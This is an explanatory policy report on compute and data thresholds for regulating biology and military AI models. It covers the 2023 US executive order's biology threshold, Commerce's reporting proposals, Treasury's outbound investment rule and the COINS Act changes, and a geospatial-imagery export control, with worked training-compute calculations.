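# Domain-specific compute and data thresholds for training military AI models

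## What is a domain threshold, and how is training compute counted?

A domain threshold is a limit on the computing power or data used to train an AI model, and it applies only to models trained on, or meant for, one field. The best-known example is the biology threshold in a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but for models trained primarily on biological sequence data (the letter sequences of DNA, RNA and proteins) the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. In principle, a state or group of states could set similar thresholds for military fields such as cyber-offence, targeting or intelligence analysis. Whether that would work depends a good deal on what the threshold measures and who can find out how much of it a model used.

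### Training in outline

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Developers train it by repeatedly feeding it data, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. A language model takes in data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and usually single amino acids in a protein model. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

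Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, uses broad data to produce a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, specialised dataset. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of the pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Yet fine-tuning and other improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A task-specific model, such as one that finds vehicles in images, is trained for a single job from the start, and the usual proportions may not hold for it. The exception Heim and Koessler note is Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning used about twice as much compute as its pre-training.

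Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chip's performance is the rate at which it can do them, measured in operations per second. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision usual in training, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

### Why regulators count operations

The appeal of a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts from the planned size of the model and dataset, and has good reason to do so anyway because large runs cost millions of dollars. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the code or data. Other measures give officials more information, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists or count its users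 until after release.

The count would still be useless if it had nothing to do with what a model can do. For general-purpose models it does, roughly. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error L falls as a power of the training compute C:

L = a × C^b, with b negative

Lower error tends to go with better performance on real tasks, though unevenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, but the score jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 operations. More capable models also tend to have greater potential for harm, but how much depends on who uses them and how well their targets can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute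 thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Researchers have studied the connection much less for narrow models.

Compute also becomes a less accurate proxy over time, because better algorithms do the same work with fewer operations. According to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, this improvement for language models is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a model trained just below a three-year-old threshold would have needed sixteen times as much compute when legislators wrote the threshold.

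### Reporting threshold, trigger, cap

A number such as 10^25 does nothing by itself. What matters is what happens to a model above it.

Under a reporting threshold, the developer has to tell an authority about the model. The 2023 US order, for example, required developers above its threshold to disclose their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model). It did not require red-teaming, although a company with no results to report would have looked careless.

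Crossing a threshold can also trigger duties to examine the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, run evaluations, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can challenge the presumption by trying to show that the model poses no such risk.

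A cap is a level above which training is forbidden. Neither the US order nor the EU Act contains one. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, and that heavier duties should rest on better evidence, such as tests of the model's abilities. Under a reporting threshold, a harmless model above the line creates some unneeded paperwork. Under a cap, that model is never built, while a dangerous model just below the line is legal, and no later test corrects either mistake. A cap therefore needs much stronger evidence linking compute to danger than a reporting threshold does.

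### Counting from the model

There is no agreed standard for counting training compute. Most published figures cover only the final pre-training run and leave out trial runs and fine-tuning. The EU Act's recitals count compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because many firms repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and recounting for each version would overwhelm everyone involved. That is sensible for chatbots, but for a military model adapted from a general-purpose one, the choice determines whether its specialised training is counted.

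The first method starts from the design of the model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, breaks training into passes. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, and each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. In the backward pass the computer works out how each weight should change, at about twice the cost of the forward pass, so four more. For a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, this gives:

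training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule is an approximation that fails for many image-recognition networks, which reuse the same weights across the whole image and so do far more than two operations per weight. For these networks, the guide suggests counting connections instead of weights. This matters when applying a threshold to software that detects vehicles.

A protein model makes a good worked example, because its developers published nearly everything the sum needs. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, describe a transformer that researchers at the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap and Tsinghua University trained on protein sequences. The largest version, xTrimoPGLM-100B, has 100 billion parameters and processed 1 trillion tokens:

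6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23

Chen and colleagues' own total is 6.2 × 10^23. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* also gives about 6 × 10^23, which is six times the biology threshold in the US order.

The token count here is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. The dataset held about 200 billion distinct tokens, so the model went through it about five times on average. An official who used the dataset's size as the token count would get 1.2 × 10^23, barely over the threshold.

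### Counting from the chips

The second method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. xTrimoPGLM-100B ran on 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. That is 163 days, or about 1.41 × 10^7 seconds. At peak speed the chips could have done:

768 × 1.41 × 10^7 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 3.4 × 10^24

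This is a ceiling. The model-based count came to 6 × 10^23, so utilisation was about 18%.

That utilization rate is low. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for language models when nothing better is known, which here would give 1.0 × 10^24, about 1.7 times too much. Chips in large clusters spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another. Chen and colleagues also report numerous hardware failures in this run and collapses in training at the switch from the first stage to the second. Abandoned attempts use chip time but add nothing to a count based on the finished model.

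Utilisation is the weak point of the method. For large runs, the figures Epoch AI collected include an assumed 10% for teams that do not try hard to optimise and a reported 62% for a system Google has used to train across many chips. Single chips reached up to 75% in Epoch AI's own experiments, but a model of this size does not fit on one. An inspector who knew only the chips and the dates could therefore place xTrimoPGLM-100B anywhere between about 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24. This may not matter much for a threshold of 10^23, because the model would fall below it only if utilisation had been under 3%. The chips' maximum output at full speed is also a useful check, since any declared figure above it must be wrong.

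Sometimes training compute can only be estimated from the hardware used. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimated from this that training took 8.1 × 10^21 operations, assuming 30% utilisation.

A rule also has to define an operation. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one combined instruction. Chip makers count this as two operations when they quote peak speeds, but some researchers count it as one, which halves every total. Counting it as one puts xTrimoPGLM-100B's training compute at 3 × 10^23 operations.

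Neither method shows what kind of data a model was trained on. The first uses only the number of tokens and the second does not use tokens at all, so both would give the same result if the trillion amino acids were replaced with newspaper text or computer code. GPT-3, a general text model, took a similar amount of compute to xTrimoPGLM-100B. A domain threshold therefore also needs the domain share, which is the fraction of a model's training that used data from the regulated field. Multiplying this share by total training compute gives the domain compute. For xTrimoPGLM-100B the share is 100%, so the domain compute is the full 6 × 10^23 operations. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations, 6% of them on protein sequences, would have the same domain compute, but its chip records would not distinguish it from a model trained on no protein data.

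### From 10^17 to 10^27

The models discussed here span about ten powers of ten in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about 4.2 times a year through more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses 4.6 times a year for the largest runs and names Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset with an estimate above 10^26. Because some developers do not disclose their figures, the last row of the table is extrapolated from Grok-3's release to October 2026. Either growth rate gives roughly 10^27.

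| Operations | What lies there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | One A100 at peak speed for about five minutes | arithmetic |
| 7 × 10^18 | The original transformer, a translation model of 2017 | Epoch AI |
| 8 × 10^21 | iGPT-L | Epoch AI |
| 10^22 and above | Leading protein and DNA models of the early 2020s, such as Meta's ESM2-15B | Epoch AI |
| 10^23 | Biology line in the 2023 US order | text of the order |
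| 6 × 10^23 | xTrimoPGLM-100B | Chen and colleagues |
| 10^25 | Line in the EU AI Act | text of the Act |
| 10^26 | General line in the 2023 US order; Grok-3 is above it | Epoch AI |
| about 10^27 | Largest runs by late 2026, if the trend has held | extrapolation |

The middle of this table shows why a field might need its own, lower threshold. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for particular biological tasks generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and even xTrimoPGLM-100B, a very large protein model, is more than 150 times below the general US threshold. A threshold high enough to single out the largest general-purpose models will therefore miss a specialised model that may be more capable in its own field. Lowering the threshold for every model would cover too many, since at least 324 models of all kinds had probably passed 10^23 operations by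 May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Applying the lower threshold to only one field keeps the list short, provided someone can tell which models belong to that field. Heim and Koessler add two conditions: compute has to track risk within the field, and the number of developers above the threshold has to stay manageable. The second is hard to meet because, at the rental prices they assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. A run of 10^23 would therefore cost around $70,000, which is within reach of a university laboratory and trivial for any defence ministry.

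## What did the 2023 US order require of biology models, and what became of it?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it two days later. The biology threshold takes up part of one sentence in section 4.2 of the 36-page order. The order was in force for just under fifteen months, and no developer's report under it has become public.

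### What section 4.2 required

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so section 4.2 did not bind developers directly. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models", which are roughly large general-purpose models that could do serious harm if misused. Commerce also had to set the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did, the thresholds were 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data".

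A company above either threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the weights, how it secured them, and its red-team results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any testing they had done on four dangers: helping non-state actors get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

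Only the biological item has much to do with a protein model, and even that fits loosely, because the order's phrase "lowering the barrier to entry" describes a chatbot coaching a novice better than a specialist's design program. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University drew this distinction in a commentary on the order, saying that chatbots might help someone gather information and plan, while biological design tools might help a user design a new pathogen or toxin, or one that screening would miss. A developer of a biological design tool could have complied fully and still told officials little about that risk.

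The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The president can demand information by regulation or subpoena, inspect books, records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In principle, US officials could therefore have visited a biotechnology company and examined its training records. No treaty gives a state that right over another state's AI laboratories.

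The same law limited what Commerce could do with the information and how it could justify asking for it. When the department later proposed a permanent rule, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it argued mostly from military need. It said that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would have to build foundation models into their products to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know how many firms were making such models and how reliable and secure the models were. It also wanted warning of what adversaries might do with them. These arguments would not support a cap, and the rule is a slightly awkward precedent for limiting military AI because the law behind it exists to keep the military supplied.

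### Gaps in the text

The order defines "omics" and "synthetic biology" but not "biological sequence data", and it contains no test for "primarily", so it was unclear how much protein or DNA data a model had to be trained on to count as biological. It also has no rule on whether fine-tuning counts towards a model's compute total. Its definition of a floating-point operation covers any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this would include storing one.

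It is also unclear which models the biology threshold covered. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in a wide range of contexts, and performs well (or could easily be made to) at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Protein models are trained on narrow data, and Meta's ESM2-15B, with 15 billion parameters, arguably fails the size requirement as well. If a model had to meet both the definition and the threshold, the biology threshold would have covered almost no models.

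The interim thresholds probably stood alone. The sentence that sets them covers "any model" above them, and a biology clause that applied to no biology models would be pointless. The 2024 proposal did not fully settle this. Its preamble describes a rule for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, while the draft text covers "any AI model training run" above the threshold.

Officials would also have found biology reports harder to check than general ones. Section 4.2 required anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster to report its location and total power, with an interim threshold of 10^20 operations per second at peak. A cluster of that size needs about twelve days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. A company training a model above the general threshold would therefore probably use a reported cluster, and officials could compare the model report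 with the cluster report. Biology runs are far too small to need such a cluster. The 768 A100 chips that trained xTrimoPGLM-100B have a combined peak of 2.4 × 10^17 operations per second, about one four-hundredth of the cluster threshold. For a biology model, officials would have had to rely on the developer's report unless they used their inspection powers.

The order mostly did not cover foreign developers. Another part of section 4.2 told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, with no lower threshold for biology models, so a foreign laboratory could have rented American chips to train a larger protein model than any yet built without triggering a report.

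### Why biology had its own number

The order doesn't explain why biology got a lower threshold, or why that threshold was 10^23. It does list weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, as the first danger in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, and it puts biological weapons first among the red-team topics. Section 4.4 also covers biological risk at length. CSET took all this as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern for AI safety. That seems right, but the concern alone doesn't determine a particular number.

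Section 4.4 also makes it unlikely that the threshold came from a finished risk analysis, because the order was still requesting the research that might have justified one. It told the Department of Homeland Security to identify which types of AI model posed the greatest chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to recommend how to regulate them. It told the Department of Defense to commission a National Academies study of how models trained on biological data might raise or lower biological risk.

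The drafters more likely based the thresholds on where the field stood. Epoch AI found over a dozen biology models within a factor of ten of the lower threshold and only xTrimoPGLM-100B above it. Commerce made a similar point about the general threshold, which in September 2024 still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Each threshold was near the top of its field, so it would cover the next generation of models but almost no existing ones.

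The next generation of models seemed close. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years, faster than for image-recognition models and about as fast as for language models. Setting a reporting threshold just ahead of that trend is sensible if the aim is to anticipate new models, but it is not evidence that a biology model becomes dangerous at 10^23 operations.

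### The models above 10^23

Three biology models have published figures that put them above the line.

| Model | Developer | Operations | Made public | Position under the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua University, China | 6 × 10^23 | 2023 | Outside its practical reach |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale, US | over 10^24 | June 2024 | Covered, on the natural reading |
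| Evo 2, larger version | Arc Institute, US | about 2 × 10^24 (arithmetic) | February 2025 | Probably covered during training |

The Chinese model was the only one known to exceed the threshold when the threshold took effect. It was not covered because it had finished training four months before Biden signed the order, and Commerce was collecting information only from US companies.

The clearest case of a model above the threshold is ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, trained to generate new proteins. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' announcement, reports that the model has 98 billion parameters and took more than 10^24 operations to train, which is at least ten times the threshold. The developers believed this was the most compute anyone had ever used on a biological model.

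Even ESM3's status under the order was open to argument, because the model learned from the structure and function of proteins as well as from their sequences. Its developers converted three-dimensional shapes into strings of symbols that a language model could read. Because laboratories have measured relatively few shapes, the developers added hundreds of millions of synthetic data points, including structures and functions that software had predicted. These strings are sequences, and they describe biology, but they are not the letters of DNA, RNA or protein. If they don't count as biological sequence data, someone would have to work out whether the rest of the training data was enough for the model to have been trained on "primarily" biological sequence data.

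Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, though this is approximate because Evo 2 is not a standard transformer. The same calculation gives 1.0 × 10^23 for the smaller version, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion letters. This is so close to the order's 10^23 threshold that whether the Arc Institute had to report the model would have depended on how the operations were counted.

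Arc released Evo 2 a month after the order was revoked, but training almost certainly began while the order stood, because a run of 2 × 10^24 operations takes weeks even on thousands of chips. The reporting duty covered ongoing and planned training as well as finished models. The order also left unclear whether a non-profit institute was one of the "companies" that had to report. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have settled this, since its definition of a company could include academic institutions and research centres.

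Galactica-120B, a language model that Meta trained mainly on scientific text, is one of a few borderline cases. Its training also used more than 10^23 operations, and the training data included protein and DNA databases. Biological data was a minority of the total, so Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably did not apply.

No report on these models is public, but that doesn't mean none was filed. The Defense Production Act protects what companies submit, and Commerce promised to treat it as confidential. In its announcement, EvolutionaryScale committed to evaluate risks before release and to keep people in government informed, but did not mention the order. It may have filed a confidential report.

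The way Commerce collected information gives some reason to doubt it, though. On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The names of the recipients are not public. Such a survey reaches only developers that officials already know about, which works for a handful of technology giants but can easily miss a project that costs $70,000 in computing time.

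### Commerce's proposal leaves biology out

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed to replace the one-off survey with a standing rule. A company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in the next six months would notify the Bureau by email on one of four dates each year. The company would then have 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

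The proposal clarified some of the order's wording. Training would include fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and a combined multiplication and addition would count as two operations.

The draft rule dropped the biology test and set a single threshold for models, 10^26. According to the request for comments, models trained primarily on biological sequence data, at the lower threshold, "will be addressed in a separate survey". No such survey has become public.

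Commerce gave no reason, but the rule's paperwork suggests one. US agencies must study how a new rule affects small organisations unless they can certify that the effect will be minor. Commerce certified this on the ground that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. It would have had much more difficulty making the same case for a threshold of 10^23, which a university group or a start-up could cross. That this drove the decision is only an inference, but a low threshold for one field does bring in developers who have no compliance department. A state that set one for military models would face the same problem with small defence contractors.

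The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce never issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule only as a proposal in its entry of the same title (2024). The interim biology test therefore remained formally in force, but without a permanent procedure to support it.

### Revocation and after

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which ended both interim thresholds. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could order the same reports again without asking Congress.

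One part of the order's biosecurity programme was later revived. Firms that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences before filling them, and Biden's order would have made federally funded researchers buy only from firms that do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that a later Trump order, number 14292, renewed this condition. The administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 then called for enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. Because the check happens when a design is about to become physical material, it works regardless of how much compute produced the design or what data the model was trained on. The requirement does not cover people who work without federal money, a gap CSET pointed out in the original version.

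The nearest federal successor to the 2023 order's model reporting requirement is a voluntary review under "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, the order invites developers to give government agencies 30 days to review "covered frontier models" before release. Because developers may decline, the review is not a reporting threshold, however officials define a covered model. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* includes Senator Ted Cruz's response that it was now Congress's turn to act.

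As of October 2026, no federal or state rule appears to have restored the duty to report a biology model at 10^23 operations. The best-known state law, California's SB 53, was signed in September 2025. It covers models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations and has no lower threshold for biology. The closest remaining threshold is 10^24 operations for biology models, in a Treasury Department rule on American investment in Chinese technology.

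## Which other rules single out military, cyber or intelligence models?

The Treasury rule with the 10^24 threshold is the outbound investment rule (31 CFR Part 850). It restricts American investment in companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Biden ordered it in August 2023, and Trump kept it in force. The final rule, the US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule is probably the best precedent for a military domain threshold, because it combines compute thresholds with purpose tests and Treasury had to explain why it wanted both. The EU's AI Act is a less useful precedent because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

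The rule places duties on Americans who buy shares in a Chinese company that trains such a model, lend to it on terms that convert into shares, form a joint venture with it or put money into certain foreign funds that invest in it. Publicly traded shares are generally exempt, and the rule does not stop a Chinese company from training a model with Chinese money. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) notes that officials do not review deals case by case. Investors have to work out whether a deal is forbidden, needs a notice to Treasury or is unaffected, and Treasury expects them to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" into the target company. The rule treats an investor who had reason to know a fact as having known it.

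### What the investment rule covers

| Consequence | Which AI systems | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Investment prohibited | Designed exclusively for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by the developer for such use | Any number |
| Investment prohibited | Trained using primarily biological sequence data | Above 10^24 |
| Investment prohibited | All others | Above 10^25 |
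| Notice required | Designed for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, but not exclusively | Any number |
| Notice required | Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Any number |
| Notice required | All others | Above 10^23 |

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and digital forensics means recovering evidence from devices and networks. Both need much the same skills as hostile hacking.

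The military rows have no minimum compute. If a Chinese start-up trains a small network to pick out armoured vehicles for the army, an American fund cannot invest in it, even if training took one chip an afternoon. A company that trains an identical network to count lorries for a logistics firm is unaffected. Military use includes weapons design, which in the final text covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A protein model intended for weapons work therefore falls under the prohibition at any size, and the 10^24 threshold matters only for biology models with other purposes.

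Treasury's investment rule sets a separate compute threshold for biology models only in its prohibition. Investors must notify Treasury about any model above 10^23 operations, whether it is a protein model, a chatbot or an image generator. The prohibition's thresholds for biology models and other models differ by a factor of ten, compared with a thousand in Biden's AI order.

The rule also depends on who the developer is. If a Chinese company is on certain US government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, the rule prohibits any deal with it that would otherwise need only a notice. An investor in a company on one of these lists therefore doesn't have to decide whether a penetration-testing model is for attack or defence.

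### How an investor is supposed to judge purpose

The purpose tests depend on the words "designed", "exclusively" and "intended", and several commenters told the Treasury Department that investors would struggle to tell them apart. Treasury replied that design concerns whether the developers built the system with a possible military or intelligence use in mind. Intention concerns what the company now plans to do with the system, whatever its original purpose. On a literal reading, the notice requirement for military systems then covers the rather odd case of a company that designed its product partly for military use but doesn't currently intend any such use.

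Treasury did not define "design" further, but it listed evidence that an investor might consider: the developer's sources of funding, its customers, how far it has customised the model, its test results, and the training data. None of this requires counting operations. A company seeking investment would expect to share most of it, though commenters warned that Chinese law could prevent a company from sharing some of it.

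One commenter wanted Treasury to replace "designed to be used" with "may be used", which would have spared investors any inquiry into design but covered almost every capable model, because a general-purpose model may be used for nearly anything. Others wanted to drop the purpose tests from the notice requirement and rely on compute alone. Treasury kept both the purpose tests and the compute threshold, partly because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Investors must file a notice for any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, so they often need not determine the developers' intent. The purpose tests cover small systems that would never reach a compute threshold.

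The tests for cyber and robotics are broad. Commenters asked Treasury to distinguish cybersecurity models that protect their owner's network from those that disrupt someone else's, and to exempt medical robots and cars. Treasury refused the exemptions because the same control software has military uses and the government wanted to see those deals. Its small concession on cybersecurity depends on fine-tuning.

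### The fine-tuning note

Fine-tuning usually takes little compute, so a threshold that counted only the compute used for fine-tuning would miss most adapted models. The investment rule addresses this by defining "develop" to include any substantive modification of someone else's product. According to the Treasury Department, a modification is substantive if it repurposes a model, advances its capabilities or removes its safeguards, but routine maintenance does not count.

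On its own, that definition would classify thousands of ordinary businesses as AI developers. Treasury therefore added Note 3 to both the prohibition and the notice requirement. The note exempts a company that customises, configures or fine-tunes another firm's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use. The exemption does not cover work with a military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance end use, or work for digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control.

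Cybersecurity is missing from that list of exceptions. A Chinese bank can fine-tune an open model to detect intrusions on its own network without affecting its American investors, but if it fine-tunes the same model to run penetration tests on that network, the exemption no longer applies. This is the closest the rule comes to separating defence from attack. The division is crude because most penetration testing is defensive, but an investor can apply it without measuring anything.

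The prohibition on American investment covers military models even if they are only used internally. For example, it applies to a defence contractor that fine-tunes a freely available model on reconnaissance reports and never sells the result.

### Where Treasury got its numbers

Treasury's 2024 proposal listed three possible thresholds for notices (10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations) and three for the general prohibition (10^24, 10^25 or 10^26). Several commenters wanted 10^26 for the prohibition, to match the AI order, and one observed that some widely available commercial models had already used 10^25. Treasury chose 10^23 for notices and 10^25 for the prohibition.

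The Treasury Department chose 10^23 by looking at how many publicly known Chinese models it would cover, and described those models as the lower end of the large models released so far. For the prohibition thresholds, it considered the AI order's thresholds, forecasts of compute growth, and the number, nature and origin of existing models at each power of ten from 10^23 to 10^26. Like the drafters of the AI order, Treasury seems to have based its thresholds largely on the models that already existed. It published no evidence that a model becomes militarily useful at 10^25 operations, or biologically dangerous at 10^24.

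One commenter argued that the link between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive and that a notice would be enough. Treasury kept the prohibition and said its prohibition thresholds covered a number of models from a country of concern, including some trained primarily on biological data. This is puzzling because xTrimoPGLM-100B, the largest Chinese protein model with a published compute total, falls only under the notice requirement. Treasury may have known of a larger model that isn't public. It may also have counted compute differently, since the chips that trained xTrimoPGLM-100B could have performed more than 10^24 operations at full speed.

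Thresholds set this way go out of date quickly. The rule requires the Treasury Secretary to review the notice threshold periodically, and Treasury expected to have to change its numbers. If training compute has kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a typical large run in October 2026 uses about fifteen times as much as one did when Treasury published the rule. Treasury had received only about 100 notices in 21 months by October 2026, covering semiconductors as well as AI, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That may mean that few Americans were investing in these companies, or that some did not report. Treasury's first penalty under the rule was for an unreported investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to the National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*.

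### The COINS Act and the plan to drop the thresholds

On 18 December 2025 Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, as part of the annual defence authorisation law. It gives the investment programme a statutory basis for seven years within the Defense Production Act, under which Commerce collected reports on AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main additions are five more countries (Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and two new sectors, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems.

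The Act sets no compute threshold. Earlier bills had largely copied the technical and end-use tests from Treasury's rule, but Mondaq's *Changes To The Outbound Investment Rule On The Horizon* explains that the final text removed them and left the details to new regulations. Treasury must issue these by 13 March 2027, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

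Treasury's proposal, published on 22 October 2026, would abolish every AI threshold in the table above. An American could not make a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, whatever its size or purpose. (The proposal calls these "super intelligence" systems because a September 2026 executive order requires agencies to use that term.) The notice requirement and the purpose tests for AI would disappear. Companies that build products on someone else's model would count as developers if they enhance or extend it. Fine-tuning for internal, non-commercial purposes would remain exempt.

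*No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes Treasury's reasons for the ban. Treasury found that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Developers can now improve a model through synthetic data and new methods applied after pre-training, so total compute is a weaker indicator of how advanced a model is than it used to be. Treasury also found that end uses had become "more challenging to isolate". Less than two years earlier, it had defended both compute thresholds and end-use tests.

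The proposal would also remove the biology threshold. It would make biotechnology a separate sector and prohibit investment based on the type of activity, such as developing drugs, making sequencing instruments or writing bioinformatics tools. According to the National Law Review, Treasury acknowledged that this could create public health risks and asked for comments on narrowing the drug category.

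This is still a proposal. Treasury set a comment deadline of 7 December 2026, and the existing rule remains in effect in the meantime, according to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). A flat ban also suits investment policy better than arms control. Treasury can cover harmless companies because the cost falls on American investors, who can put their money elsewhere, but no state would agree to stop training AI models altogether to limit a few military ones.

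### A control on software that trains image detectors

The closest thing to an existing American control on training a targeting or intelligence model has no compute threshold. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created control number 0D521 for certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. Exporters needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada, with an exception only for the US government.

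The control applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition model, for analysing geospatial images and point clouds, which are sets of measured points in space. The software also had to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It has a graphical interface in which a user can mark objects such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples.
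2. It adjusts the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation, so that they vary less.
3. It trains the network on the positive and negative examples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

Rotation matters because a lorry photographed from above can point in any direction. The criteria describe a fairly specific product, a tool that would let an analyst who can't program build a detector for a new kind of object.

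The control covers only software that meets all of the criteria. A programmer does not need the controlled software to train the same detector from a command line instead of a graphical interface, or to use a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The control also does not cover the trained detector, the images or the chips. Exporters can easily tell whether such a narrow control applies, but a capable military laboratory would have little trouble doing without the software.

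0D521 was a temporary control. It belongs to a series of control numbers that last one year, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can extend twice if the US government has asked the relevant international body to adopt the control. For 0D521, that body was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. According to the Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the United States submitted its proposal on time, but because of the pandemic the group did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. The Bureau extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022, to 6 January 2023.

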